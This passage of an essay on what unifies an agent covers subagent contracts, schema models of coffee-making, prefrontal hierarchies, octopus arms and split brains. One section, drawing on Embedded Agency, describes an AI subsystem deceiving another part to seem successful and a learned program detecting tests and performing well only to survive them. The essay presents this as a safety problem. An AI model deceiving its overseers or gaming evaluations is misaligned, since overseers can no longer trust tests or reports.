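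Wentworth also argued that, given a finite set of options, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that don't go in a circle. He suggested that people are roughly like such a committee. Their choices often depend on what they already have, as one would expect if each of several parts could veto a change. Another of his examples was a market, where traders accept only exchanges that leave none of them worse off, and the outcome depends on who became rich along the way.

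Many patterns of choice can be represented by a committee, but this is weak evidence that a person contains one, since a single process with a list of permitted swaps could make the same choices. The veto rule also leaves some choices undetermined. If the men have a cheese pizza and can swap it for either mushroom or anchovy, both options are improvements, and the rule allows either.

### The contract

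The researcher Nate Soares later changed Wentworth's mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that the committee can't be exploited but misses gains its members could secure by contract.

Suppose the two men start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. With their vetoes in place, they have a 4 in 64 chance of ending up with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy. In return, David has a two-thirds chance of giving up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni, decided by a random draw as soon as they have signed.

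| Final topping | Chance with vetoes | Chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 |

Pepperoni gains the 3 chances in 64 that mushroom loses, and nothing else changes. Each man's expected utility rises from about 3.23 to 3.28.

The draw is meant to keep the chance of anchovy the same. If David gave up his veto without the draw, the chance of anchovy would fall to 7 in 64. He would still gain slightly with the utilities above, but he would lose if he liked anchovy almost as much as sausage. With the draw, both men are sure to gain as long as they rank the toppings in this order, whatever their exact utilities.

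After the draw, a utility function describes the committee's choices. If David has given up his veto, the order is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he has kept it, pepperoni and anchovy remain deadlocked, but they can now have the same utility because both rank below sausage and above mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain of this kind is available whenever a system's preferences are *strongly incomplete*, meaning that it prefers one option to another and has no ranking between a third option and either of them. If no three options are related this way, a utility function already fits the system's preferences. They conclude that a group of subagents has an incentive to make contracts until it behaves like a single agent maximising one utility function.

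The two posts differ in what they expect of a well-functioning system. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker J expects real systems to avoid money pumps but seldom to take every guaranteed gain. N replies that sufficiently competent participants would not pass up guaranteed gains. Both could be right about different systems. Whether a person's parts can collect such a gain depends on whether they can make and keep contracts. Bratman's plans may be one way to do this, since someone who has settled on Daytona Beach stops weighing it against Poughkeepsie.

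Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in their argument. Their committee looks ahead when it signs the contract but considers only present tastes when it trades. If nearby vegetarians offered sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, the men might want mushroom in order to trade it away, and would want it less as time ran out. A contract would then have to cover values that change. If the men disagreed about which offers were likely, they might find no draw acceptable to both, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement, as Critch's parts do. Bargaining could also break down. Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), disputes the conclusion. He argues that an agent can keep incomplete preferences and still avoid outcomes that are worse by its own ranking, if it chooses among whole plans and takes account of what it has already turned down.

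### Pooling that helps every member

The pizza contract example starts with John and David as agents and doesn't examine their parts. Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo wanted a theory that would apply at every level. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they represent a subagent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes. Its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability, so it is better off when outcomes it rates as more probable occur.

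They combine subagents by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

*P*(*x*) ∝ *P*₁(*x*)^*w*₁ × *P*₂(*x*)^*w*₂ × …

The *w*s are weights that add up to 1. For example, suppose one subagent gives stew, fish and curry probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. Each subagent's average utility, by its own measure, rises from −0.36 to −0.32, because their shared favourite has become more likely. If we averaged the probabilities instead, each subagent's utility would fall to about −0.45.

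Lee, Kondor and Ngo proved that simply averaging the members' probabilities can never make every member strictly better off. Multiplying them can, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the pooled probability lies between those of the members, so at least one of them moves away from the outcome it favours.

This is a precise account of when joining a larger agent benefits each subagent, and the same step can combine those larger agents into still larger ones. It uses one set of numbers to represent both what a subagent expects and what it favours. This avoids Mongin's difficulty, but it means the account cannot represent a subagent that expects rain and wants sunshine.

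In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit notes that game theory describes agents that deal with one another as equals. It has no comparable way to describe the relation between a company and its employees when both have goals and each affects the other's goals. He asks for mathematics that treats the whole and its parts as agents at once.

In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), Ngo suggests treating a mind as a coalition whose members need incentives to cooperate. A weighted sum of the parts' preferences does not provide these incentives, because a part can gain by exaggerating how much it wants something. In the choice between company, solitude and one friend, the friend wins under equal weights with a total of 12. If the part that likes crowds claims that company is worth 20 to it, company wins instead. Kulveit's and Ngo's essays are more research programmes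 than theories, but exaggeration is a problem for any agreement that depends on what the parts report.

### Parts that work against the whole

A part may also pursue its own goal without being party to any agreement. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls the problem of preventing this *subsystem alignment*. The paper is concerned with artificial agents, but Mrs GP's left hand is a human example.

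Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to judge its own success. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the other, its easiest way to seem successful may be to deceive the part that forms beliefs. So a design can work while its parts are about equally powerful and fail when one outgrows the other. They conclude that an agent should not depend on outwitting its own parts.

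An agent can hardly avoid having parts with narrower goals, because dividing a task may be the only efficient way to do it. A system that builds houses might assign the stairs to a subsystem. If the subsystem's only goal is to build good stairs, it may build stairs that ruin the house. But if it has to understand everything that makes a house good, dividing the task has not simplified it. The subsystem needs a goal that is narrower than the whole system's but still depends on it.

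A manager also has to reward its worker for the right thing. Dayan and Hinton's feudal managers could safely reward a worker for going east, because a worker could only move about the maze. A more capable worker might find it easier to convince its manager that it had gone east than to go there.

Some parts with their own goals arise without anyone designing them. A process that searches many possible programs for one that makes good pizza might settle on a program that pursues kneading and chopping for their own sake. Nobody notices the difference as long as those activities lead to good pizza. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things. In the worst case, the program detects that it is being tested and performs well to survive the test. Testing is then a poor safeguard, just as watching a program print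 1 a billion times doesn't show that it will never print 0.

This limits what agreement can explain. John and David know of each other, can say what they want and can each block the other. A hidden part meets none of these conditions, and a part much stronger than the rest has little reason to bargain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that anything in control, meaning able to set goals and reliably achieve them, needs some alignment among its subsystems. Their goals must fit the higher goals they serve and, where the subsystems overlap, one another. The paper requires only *sufficient* alignment, which is much less than a single shared utility function. The woman can still plan her evening when her resting part and working part want to spend it differently.

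### Whether an enforced agreement is a director

Suppose John has signed the contract, the pizza is mushroom, and the waiter offers anchovy. John now wants back the veto he gave up. Whether the agreement involves a director depends on what stops him from using it.

The restaurant's manager might hold the contract and make the swap over John's protests. The manager sets what each man does in order to serve the ranking they agreed on, so he is a director as defined here. He did not choose the ranking, but in Aquinas's account, reason also commands without choosing its last end. If a person's parts need an enforcer like this, she still has a director, and the parts' agreement explains where its aims come from.

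John might instead keep his word because he and David eat together every week, and David would stop cooperating if he didn't. Each man then responds to the other, and no single structure determines what both do. Their choices may fit one utility function perfectly, but that function only describes the choices and need not exist anywhere in the restaurant.

Or the two men might come to like what they agreed on, so that John no longer wants to refuse the anchovy. This needs neither an enforcer nor a threat. It would also end the committee, because both members would now have the same goals.

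So an agent whose parts agree does not need a director, though an agreement that holds only by force does have one. Agreement also does little to explain the unity of an action. If the woman's parts agree on a nap followed by letters, the nap and the letters are still two actions. Agreement doesn't seem to be enough for the unity of an agent either. After signing the contract, John and David are still two people, even if one utility function describes every pizza they order. If the talks had failed, John could have eaten alone. But the woman's wish to rest and her wish to work shared one body and one evening even before they agreed, which is why they have to agree with each other and not with John's wishes.

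## Does organised behaviour show a controller organised the same way?

The steps people list for making tea fall into groups. Lifting and tilting the pot are parts of pouring, and pouring is part of making tea. Many psychologists have inferred from such lists that the brain is organised the same way, with a representation of the whole task directing representations of its parts. Here the accounts of what unifies an agent start to make different predictions. Those who believe in control hierarchies expect to find this structure in the brain, and those who think local processes are enough expect not to. Anscombe's account is compatible with either result.

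### Why a chain is not enough

The psychologist Karl Lashley gave the classic argument for a plan in 1951. He was attacking the theory that each movement in a sequence sets off the next.

One of his arguments is that some movements follow each other too quickly for feedback from one to trigger the next. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* gives typing and playing an instrument as cases where the gap between movements is often too short. A typist who writes 100 words a minute presses about eight keys a second, and the feel of each keystroke would have to arrive before the next one starts.

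That excludes chains that run through the senses, but a quicker chain could run inside the brain, with each command triggering the next directly. Another of Lashley's arguments works against both kinds. A typist who has just pressed T needs H if the word is "the" and E if the word is "tea", so pressing T cannot by itself determine what comes next. He concluded that the typist must also have some representation of the whole sequence, which he called a schema.

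The argument proves that something must carry information about context. A higher-level plan that directs the movements would do this, but so would a memory of what has happened so far, even one held by the same process that selects the movements. Psychologists mostly built models with a higher-level plan.

### Coffee from a tree of schemas

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published a detailed model of this kind in 2000. Their program, which makes a cup of instant coffee, consists of nodes arranged in a tree. A node at the bottom stands for a simple action such as picking something up, and higher nodes stand for larger parts of the task. Active nodes pass activation down to the nodes below them, while nodes on the same level compete by suppressing one another. Goal nodes between the levels hold back activation until the earlier steps are complete. A bottom node switches itself off after its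 action, but a higher node, such as the one for adding sugar, has to stay on through scooping, pouring and stirring until the program has achieved all of that node's subgoals.

Cooper and Shallice then damaged the program. It left steps out when they weakened the influence of higher nodes on lower ones, and repeated steps when they weakened the competition between nodes. Many of its errors matched those of patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who, after brain damage, have trouble with everyday tasks involving several objects.

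Botvinick and Plaut (2004) present the best-known challenge to this model in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*. They admire the range of errors the model reproduces but object that it assumes part of what it should explain, because it doesn't show how a gate detects that the earlier steps are complete. They also ask how anyone could learn such a tree. To form a schema for adding sugar, a learner has to know where adding sugar begins and ends, and there is evidence that people rely partly on prior knowledge of the sequence to find such boundaries.

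One objection to modelling control as a tree concerns a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two. If the tree has a single node for adding sugar, the amount can't vary with the customer. If it has a node for each amount, the tree represents the three preparations as unrelated routines, although they share nearly all their steps.

This counts against a tree whose upper levels can only switch lower routines on and off, as the check on the nail does in Miller and colleagues' hammering example. It is much weaker against hierarchies whose upper level adjusts the lower level's target. One sugar routine with a blank for the number of spoonfuls would suit all three customers, and Botvinick and Plaut accept that designers could add some sensitivity of this sort.

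### Coffee from fifty units

Botvinick and Plaut's alternative is a recurrent neural network, made of simple units whose connections form loops, so that activity at one step affects activity at the next. Some input units register the object the network is looking at, and others register the object it is holding. Output units stand for actions such as pouring, stirring or looking at the spoon. Between the inputs and outputs are 50 hidden units, all connected to one another. No unit stands for a whole task or subtask, such as making coffee or adding sugar.

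They trained the network on complete sequences, changing its connections slightly whenever it failed to produce the right next action. It learned four ways of making coffee, with either the sugar or the cream added first and the sugar taken from either a bowl or a packet. It also learned two ways of making tea. One version of the coffee task has 37 steps, and one version of the tea task has 20. Both tasks can include exactly the same routine for adding sugar, which raises Lashley's problem. In each of the situations below, the network has just stirred the cup.

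| Progress so far | Object in view | Object in hand | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, with the coffee stirred in | Cup of brown liquid | Spoon | Look at the sugar |
| Coffee, with the sugar stirred in | Cup of brown liquid | Spoon | Look at the cream |
| Tea, with the sugar stirred in | Cup of brown liquid | Spoon | Put the spoon down |

The network's visual input is the same for all three cups, because dissolved sugar is invisible and tea is as brown as coffee. Its last action was also the same in each case, so any information that helps select the right step must come from the state of its hidden units.

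After training, Botvinick and Plaut let the network run 300 times without correction. In 200 runs, a cue at the first step specified which drink to make, and in the other 100 there was no cue. The network made no errors in any run, and without a cue it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

The hidden units go through nearly the same series of patterns whether the network is adding sugar to tea or to coffee, because the actions are the same. Small differences between the patterns in the two tasks preserve the information about which drink it is making until the end of the sugar routine, when that information determines the next step. Other small differences record whether the sugar is already in. The network can also serve the waiter's three customers, using similar patterns for the steps that their orders share.

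So a system can meet Lashley's requirement without a higher-level schema that controls the actions. The network's behaviour is nested, since it completes the sugar routine within a longer task and uses the same routine in another task. Yet the same units keep track of the task and select each movement.

### Cream in the tea

Botvinick and Plaut also wanted their network to fail as people do. They added random noise to the hidden units, using small amounts to represent distraction in a healthy person and larger amounts to represent brain damage.

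When a little noise was added, the network's mistakes resembled those in the diaries James Reason collected, such as putting on gardening boots on the way to the car. Most occurred where one routine ended and another began, and they usually consisted of a complete routine in the wrong place. The network added sugar twice, for example, or left it out. Its most common mistake with tea was to add cream, which it had learned to add only to coffee.

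People tend to slip from a rarer task into a more familiar one. To see whether the network would too, Botvinick and Plaut retrained it with different proportions of tea-making and coffee-making. The odds of it adding cream, a coffee-making step, to the tea were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common.

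The network also led to the counterintuitive prediction that distraction halfway through a routine should cause more mistakes than distraction at the end, even though the mistakes appear only after the routine is over. The patterns for "sugar already added" and "sugar still to add" are most alike in the middle of adding cream, where the difference doesn't affect what to do, so noise can easily turn one into the other. The mistake appears only once the cream is in and the next step depends on whether sugar has been added. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested this by repeatedly interrupting people as they made coffee, and interruptions in mid-routine did cause more errors.

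As the noise increased, the network began to resemble patients. One measure is the proportion of actions that fall outside any completed routine, which rose from 1 per cent to 58 per cent in the network. Myrna Schwartz and colleagues found that it was about half in a patient making coffee at breakfast a month after his disorder began.

The more errors patients make overall, the larger the share of those errors that are omissions. The network reproduced this pattern, which Cooper and Shallice's program had failed to do. Picking things up and putting them down are possible in many situations, so a very noisy network tends to produce these actions and omit more specific ones, such as opening the cream. But at one level of noise, omissions made up 77 per cent of the network's errors, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in studies of patients, although they are a large majority in the patients who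 make the most errors.

The interruption experiment is better evidence for the network than the similarity between its slips and people's, because the prediction came before the result. A tree of schemas and a network without schemas can both add sugar twice, so we learn little about which one a person resembles when she makes the same mistake. Someone could also build a hierarchy whose upper level loses track of the sugar most easily in the middle of a routine, but they would have to add that feature, whereas in the network it arises from how training arranged the patterns.

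### Whether goals do any work

The two sides debated this in the *Psychological Review* in 2006. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, took their opponents to be claiming that schemas and goals are epiphenomenal in routine behaviour, meaning that they describe it but do not help cause it. Cooper and Shallice compared the two programs and defended the traditional view that schemas and goals do help cause routine behaviour.

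In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006), Botvinick and Plaut replied that their critics had mistaken superficial features of one program for parts of the theory, and had underestimated what recurrent networks can do. In *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed* (2006), Cooper and Shallice rejected this assessment and objected to some of the changes that Botvinick and Plaut had made to their program in reply.

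This kind of exchange is hard to settle because nobody agrees on how much of a program is the theory. If the network fails at something, its critics can blame the absence of schemas, while its defenders can blame the training or the choice of inputs and try again. Defenders of the tree can do the same, because its gates could work in several ways.

The more serious problem for the network is that, according to *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action*, it can't account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour. The paper also objects that the network's training is implausible. One of the network's noisy runs illustrates the first objection. The network took the lid off the sugar bowl, picked up the spoon and stirred the cup without having scooped any sugar. It then added the cream and drank the coffee, with every later step correct. After a mistake, the network tends to return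 to a familiar sequence, which is not the same as returning to the goal, since a person who wanted sugar would have gone back for it.

Habits do sometimes run on like this, as in the example of the man in the gardening boots. But *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine when the circumstances changed. The network mainly learns which steps usually go together, whereas people's choice of action in these experiments also depended on other things.

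The network therefore shows that nested behaviour need not come from nested schemas, but it is a poor model of a goal-directed agent because it lacks much of the persistence and plasticity that Nagel described. A defender of schemas could reasonably argue that goals start to matter when the usual sequence fails, for example when the sugar bowl is empty.

Even then, one can accept that an agent has goals and subgoals and still doubt that its controller is arranged as a hierarchy. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, in *The Goal Circuit Model*, attribute the hierarchical structure of action to the goals and subgoals it serves. The woman adds sugar to sweeten the tea, and sweetens the tea to please her visitor. These ends form a hierarchy, but one process could represent all three and use them to select each movement.

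### Abstract rules and the front of the brain

Badre and Desrochers (2019), in *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, also begin with someone making coffee. They say that she keeps an overarching goal in mind while she sets and carries out subgoals, such as grinding the beans, and that most routine tasks need control at several levels. If they mean that the task itself requires these levels, the network that makes coffee with a single set of hidden units is a counterexample. Human brains may still use several levels of control, and researchers have looked for them directly.

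Researchers have mostly used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They have focused mainly on the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the outer side of the frontal lobes that helps people keep rules and goals in mind. They have tested the proposal that its areas form a series, with those nearer the front dealing with more abstract rules.

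Etienne Koechlin and colleagues (2003) compared situations in which different things determined how a person should respond. In some, the correct response to a signal depended on the block of trials in which it appeared. This kind of control was associated with activity further forward in the frontal lobes.

David Badre and Mark D'Esposito (2007) varied the number of levels in a decision. In a one-level decision, a person might see red and press the left key. In a two-level decision, one feature of the picture determines how she should treat another. For example, she might have to respond to the colour if the outline is square and to the texture if it is round. The two-level decisions produced activity nearer the front of the brain than the one-level decisions did.

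These experiments support a gradient of abstraction. They give less support to the idea that each area directs the one behind it, because two areas can process different kinds of rules without either setting the other's targets. The tasks also involve a different kind of nesting from making tea. They require using one rule to choose another, while making tea requires completing routines that are part of a longer task. An area might be involved in one kind of nesting but not the other.

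Nee and D'Esposito (2016), in *The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex*, used dynamic causal modelling to find out which brain areas influence which. In this technique, researchers propose several patterns of influence among areas and calculate how well each would account for the recorded activity. If one area influences the others more strongly than they influence it, that is a reason to place it higher in the order of control.

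Nee and D'Esposito again found the gradient of abstraction from back to front, and the influences between areas were asymmetrical, as one would expect in a hierarchy. But the area at the top of the hierarchy was in the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex. When the task was demanding, connections towards this area changed in a way that suggested it was combining information from the other areas. In a 2018 review of the evidence, Badre and Nee also placed the top of the hierarchy behind the frontmost part of this region.

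On this revised view, the frontmost areas deal with the most abstract matters but do not seem to be in charge. They are roughly like the people in a government department who think about the next thirty years and advise a minister, who decides what happens this week. The revision matters for the wider question because theorists had assumed that the order of abstraction was also the order of control.

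The middle area is plausibly part of what Buehler calls the executive system, but it would be premature to call it the agent's director. The study compared areas within the lateral prefrontal cortex, so it does not show what, if anything, directs that region as a whole. An area that receives more influence as the work gets harder may also be where several processes jointly determine what the agent does, rather than the source of their instructions. The 2018 paper *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops* describes the architecture of this kind of control as still under debate.

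### Hierarchies that learn, and plans that nobody built in

Researchers know how a trained agent is designed and can change that design, so they can test what a hierarchy contributes. By 2019, hierarchical reinforcement learning methods, such as those using options or feudal managers, had done well on difficult tasks. One possible explanation was that the tasks themselves had levels and the agents succeeded by matching them.

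In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the possible benefits of hierarchy. A hierarchical agent may learn what to do more easily because it chooses among a few meaningful goals rather than thousands of small movements. It may also explore better because a high-level choice commits it to one direction for many steps, whereas an agent that chooses randomly at every step tends to jitter around its starting point. They tested these explanations on tasks that involved walking, navigation and moving objects.

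On these tasks, the hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration, which let the agents discover good behaviour. Ordinary agents given simpler ways of exploring, inspired by the hierarchical ones, did about as well as the hierarchical agents.

The result is several years old, concerns the learning methods of its time, and is limited in what it shows about tasks like making coffee. Nachum and colleagues point out that the advantage of hierarchy is especially puzzling when the agent can observe everything relevant to its next choice, but someone making coffee can't see whether there is sugar in the cup. A separate upper level might be more useful in a task that requires memory, though Botvinick and Plaut's network shows that memory alone does not require one.

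A more recent experiment concerns planning, which many people would expect to need a special mechanism. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked squares. Planning ahead helps because the player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into the wrong corner may stay there for good. The agent, called DRC, is a general-purpose neural network that learns from reward. Its designers gave it no procedure for trying out moves in advance and no model of how the warehouse would respond.

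Bush and colleagues used probes, simple programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. They found that the Sokoban agent's activity contained plans, including which way each box would go, before the agent acted on them. When they tracked how these plans formed, the process strongly resembled a search that works forward from the present position and backward from the goal, extending several parts of the plan at the same time.

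A probe can pick up information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans inside the network. This changed the agent's behaviour, which shows that the plans helped to produce it. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to do better when given extra time to compute, as one would expect if it used that time to plan.

The coffee network may have a plan even though its nested behaviour came from a design with no nested parts. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied has a plan that controls what it does, although its design includes no planner. A diagram of a network's connections is therefore as unreliable a guide to its control as a list of its actions. The Sokoban findings do not establish that the plan is hierarchical, or that a separate part of the network imposes it.

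### Interventions that would settle it

To find nested control, researchers have to change one process and see what happens to another. Botvinick and Plaut give a small example. They took their network at the end of adding sugar to tea, kept the cup and spoon in view, and shifted the activity of its hidden units in small steps towards their pattern at the same point in making coffee. The network's tendency to put down the spoon weakened, and its tendency to look at the cream strengthened.

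So the information about the task controls the next action. But this is not yet a hierarchy of control, in which one process sets the targets of another, because the units that Botvinick and Plaut shifted also select the action. To show that there are two levels, a researcher would have to change the task without disturbing the routine. Suppose a person is stirring sugar into tea, and the researcher could change only the state that represents which drink she is making, from tea to coffee. If her control is nested, she should go on stirring and reach for the cream when she has finished.

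The opposite change, in which the researcher alters the sugar routine itself so that the spoonful is heaped, is just as informative. If the controller is a tree with a single node for that routine, the change should be the same in tea and coffee. If it is a network that stores the two versions in overlapping patterns, the change might be large in one drink and small in the other. In either case, the state that represents the drink should stay the same.

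In brains, the nearest practical equivalent is to disrupt one area briefly, for instance with magnetic pulses, while recording from others. If the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex controls the areas in front of and behind it, disrupting it should alter their activity more than disrupting them alters its activity. Researchers would have to repeat this with different tasks. If the middle area controls the others when people apply abstract rules but is controlled by them when people make coffee, the brain is a heterarchy that looks like a hierarchy in experiments using only one kind of task.

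The tasks must also give a higher process something to do. During a familiar routine a director may be idle, like Frankfurt's coasting driver, so disrupting the director might have no effect. A better time would be when the sugar bowl turns out to be empty and the woman has to decide whether to look for honey.

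## Whether an animal with a divided nervous system acts as one

If central direction is what makes many movements one action, actions should lose their unity where it is weak or missing. Researchers can rarely test this by switching off one process in a healthy brain and leaving the rest alone, but some nervous systems have few connections between their parts or have lost some. Most of an octopus's nerve cells lie outside its brain. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of a patient's brain. The ants in a colony share no nervous system.

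### What counts as central

The philosopher Tyler Burge argues in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009), and again in a book the following year, that an action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that issues from "the individual's central behavioral capacities, not purely from subsystems" (quoted in Pollon, 2019, *Agency in the Natural World*). It doesn't require intentions or beliefs. A paramecium, which has only one cell, acts when it turns its gullet toward food and eats, because the whole organism takes part. Protein passing through its membrane is not an action. Shivering, coughing and sneezing can be attributed to the whole animal, but Burge thinks they normally come from peripheral systems, so they are not actions either.

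This criterion is weaker than requiring a director, because an animal could have several central capacities with none in charge of the others. But the criterion is only as clear as the word "central", and Pollon argues that nobody can say which capacities count as central.

Burge suggests that in larger animals the central processes are roughly those that the central nervous system controls. Pollon replies that the central nervous system controls almost everything, including Burge's examples of what is not action. The hypothalamus starts shivering, and the brain stem controls coughs and sneezes. In a single cell, the obvious centre is the nucleus, which regulates nearly every process through the genes but does not steer the cell. When an alga swims toward light, sensors in its membrane let charged particles into the cell, and these change the beat of the hairs that propel the alga.

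Someone could count only the cerebral hemispheres as central. Pollon points out that most of the brain's representing happens there, so the criterion would then depend on representation, and the paramecium would no longer meet it. Burge offers his criterion as a rough guide to clear examples, not a definition. Pollon thinks this makes the criterion worse, since no biological finding could then count against it.

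He is right that no organ marks the boundary. A better reading is that a process is central to the extent that it can use information from many parts of the animal to adjust what many parts do. A sneeze coordinates muscles in the chest, throat and face, but uses little information about the tea the woman is pouring. On this reading, centrality comes in degrees, and a process could be central for one task and not for another. Digestion remains a problem, because it too responds to what the rest of the body is doing.

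### An octopus and its arms

About 330 million of an octopus's 500 million neurons lie in its peripheral nervous system, which runs through the arms, according to *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*. Each arm has hundreds of suckers, each with thousands of sensory cells. An octopus uses its eyes to find a promising patch of reef, then pushes several arms into crevices and feels for shrimps and crabs it cannot see.

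To reach for something, an octopus sends a bend travelling along an arm toward the tip. To test whether the brain controls this movement throughout, Germán Sumbre and colleagues (2001) studied arms they had disconnected from the brain. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* reports that a short train of electrical pulses to an arm's nerve cord produced the typical extension. The arm therefore has its own program for reaching. In an intact octopus, the brain may need to set only three or four quantities: two for the direction of the arm's base, one to drive the bend forward, and possibly one to control how far the arm lengthens.

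The experiment showed that the arm itself controls how it reaches. It did not show that an arm can decide what to reach for, because the experimenters supplied the signal and the arm had no target.

Besides extending, detached octopus arms grip, probe and pull back from harmful things, as *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* describes. In one experiment they accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in quinine, which is noxious to them. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* reports that the number of nerve impulses in a detached arm in the first tenth of a second after a stimulus predicts how the arm will move. So an arm can sense a stimulus and select between at least two responses by itself.

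But the brain regulates even the rejection of bad food. *Designing Brains for Pain* reports that octopuses left with only the lower part of the brain could no longer reject objects, but could if the surgery also spared a region called the inferior frontal system. Evidently, one part of the brain holds the reflex back and another releases it. Much of the brain's control here consists of restraint. The same may be true in people, judging by the unintended actions of an anarchic hand, which lacks that restraint.

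For a long time, it was unclear how precisely the octopus brain can direct a single arm. Stimulating the basal lobes, the highest centres for movement, made several arms move in the same way, and researchers could not get one chosen arm to move alone. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* concludes that the octopus brain has no point-for-point map of the body and that it sends commands to many arms at once.

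Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) gave octopuses a task that required them to guide one arm by sight. An octopus had to reach through a tube into one of three compartments, choosing the one with a visible mark that showed it held food. The octopus could see the mark through the transparent maze, but its arm had to leave the water on the way, so it could not follow the taste of food in the water. Most of the octopuses learned the task. Their arms also felt their way through the maze, which suggests that the octopus chose the destination by sight while the arm controlled the details of the movement.

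An octopus can therefore steer one arm using information that the arm does not have. The stimulation experiments don't contradict this, since applying a current to a lobe only crudely imitates what the lobe does in a living animal. The maze doesn't show, however, that the brain steers every reach. *Sensorial Hierarchy in Octopus vulgaris's Food Choice* notes that octopuses may combine their senses centrally, peripherally or both, and that the contribution of each sense is still poorly understood.

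The findings fit a control hierarchy with capable lower levels, and also Aquinas's idea of an instrument that, like the soldier, also moves itself. The detached arms, which grip and recoil without the brain, support the idea of control without a director, but the reach through the maze does not. The findings give less support to the theory of agreement. An arm that prefers plain sardine to bitter sardine has a very simple goal, but nobody in these experiments observed two arms settling a difference. Anscombe's order of reasons doesn't apply directly, since an octopus cannot answer "Why?", although the steered arm does move for the sake of the food.

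The hard case for Burge is the most common one, in which an octopus's arm searches a crevice while the brain attends to something else. Whether the octopus is searching, or only its arm, depends on whether the rest of the animal can intervene in the search, as Frankfurt's driver can intervene while his car coasts. One could test this by showing the octopus a predator while the arm is out of sight under a rock. If the arm lets go of a crab and withdraws, the animal was guiding the search all along, even if the brain had sent the arm no instruction for a minute.

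### What the hands and the voice report

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres between the two cerebral hemispheres. When surgeons cut all of it to stop seizures from spreading, the result is what researchers call a split brain. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found a way to show each hemisphere something different. What a person sees to the left of where she is looking goes to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. What she sees to the right goes to the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

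In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the neuroscientist Michael Miller describes the typical result. With her eyes closed, a patient can name a comb held in her right hand. She can't name it when it is in her left hand, but when asked to use it, she combs her hair. In another well-known case, a patient called Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. His remarks showed that he didn't know why.

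Sperry and Gazzaniga's work convinced many people that cutting the corpus callosum gives each hemisphere its own consciousness. Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this view in *Split brain* (2017), a study of two patients. They showed the patients objects at various places on a screen, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017). The patients could not compare an object on the left with one on the right, which confirmed the older finding. But whether they answered aloud or with either hand, they could report when something had appeared anywhere on the screen, where it was, and often what it was.

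These results concern both divided perception and divided action, which the phrase "split brain" does not distinguish. Perception is divided if the patient cannot combine what she sees on the left with what she sees on the right. Action is divided if what guides one hand cannot influence what the other hand or the voice does. A patient could have divided perception without divided action. She might be unable to tell whether a cup on her left matches one on her right, and still be able to pick up either cup with either hand because she wants tea.

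An experiment in Sperry's own laboratory, described in *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), showed signs of this combination. Patients saw a face made of two different halves, one on each side. When they had to pick out the matching face from a set, they mostly chose the one that matched the left half. They did this with either hand, although the left hemisphere, which mainly controls the right hand, should have seen only the right half.

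Action can also divide, so that each hand does something organised but the two do not act together. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a patient who was asked how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached across and forced them down. After several more attempts, she held up three fingers on one hand and one on the other, and then her hands began to fight.

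### Why the two sides might still cooperate

De Haan and colleagues come from both sides of the dispute, which is unusual for a review. They agreed that perception in split-brain patients is largely divided, that control of action seems unified under some conditions, and that the evidence could not settle whether a patient has one consciousness or two. They set out three explanations for the apparent unity, any combination of which could be true.

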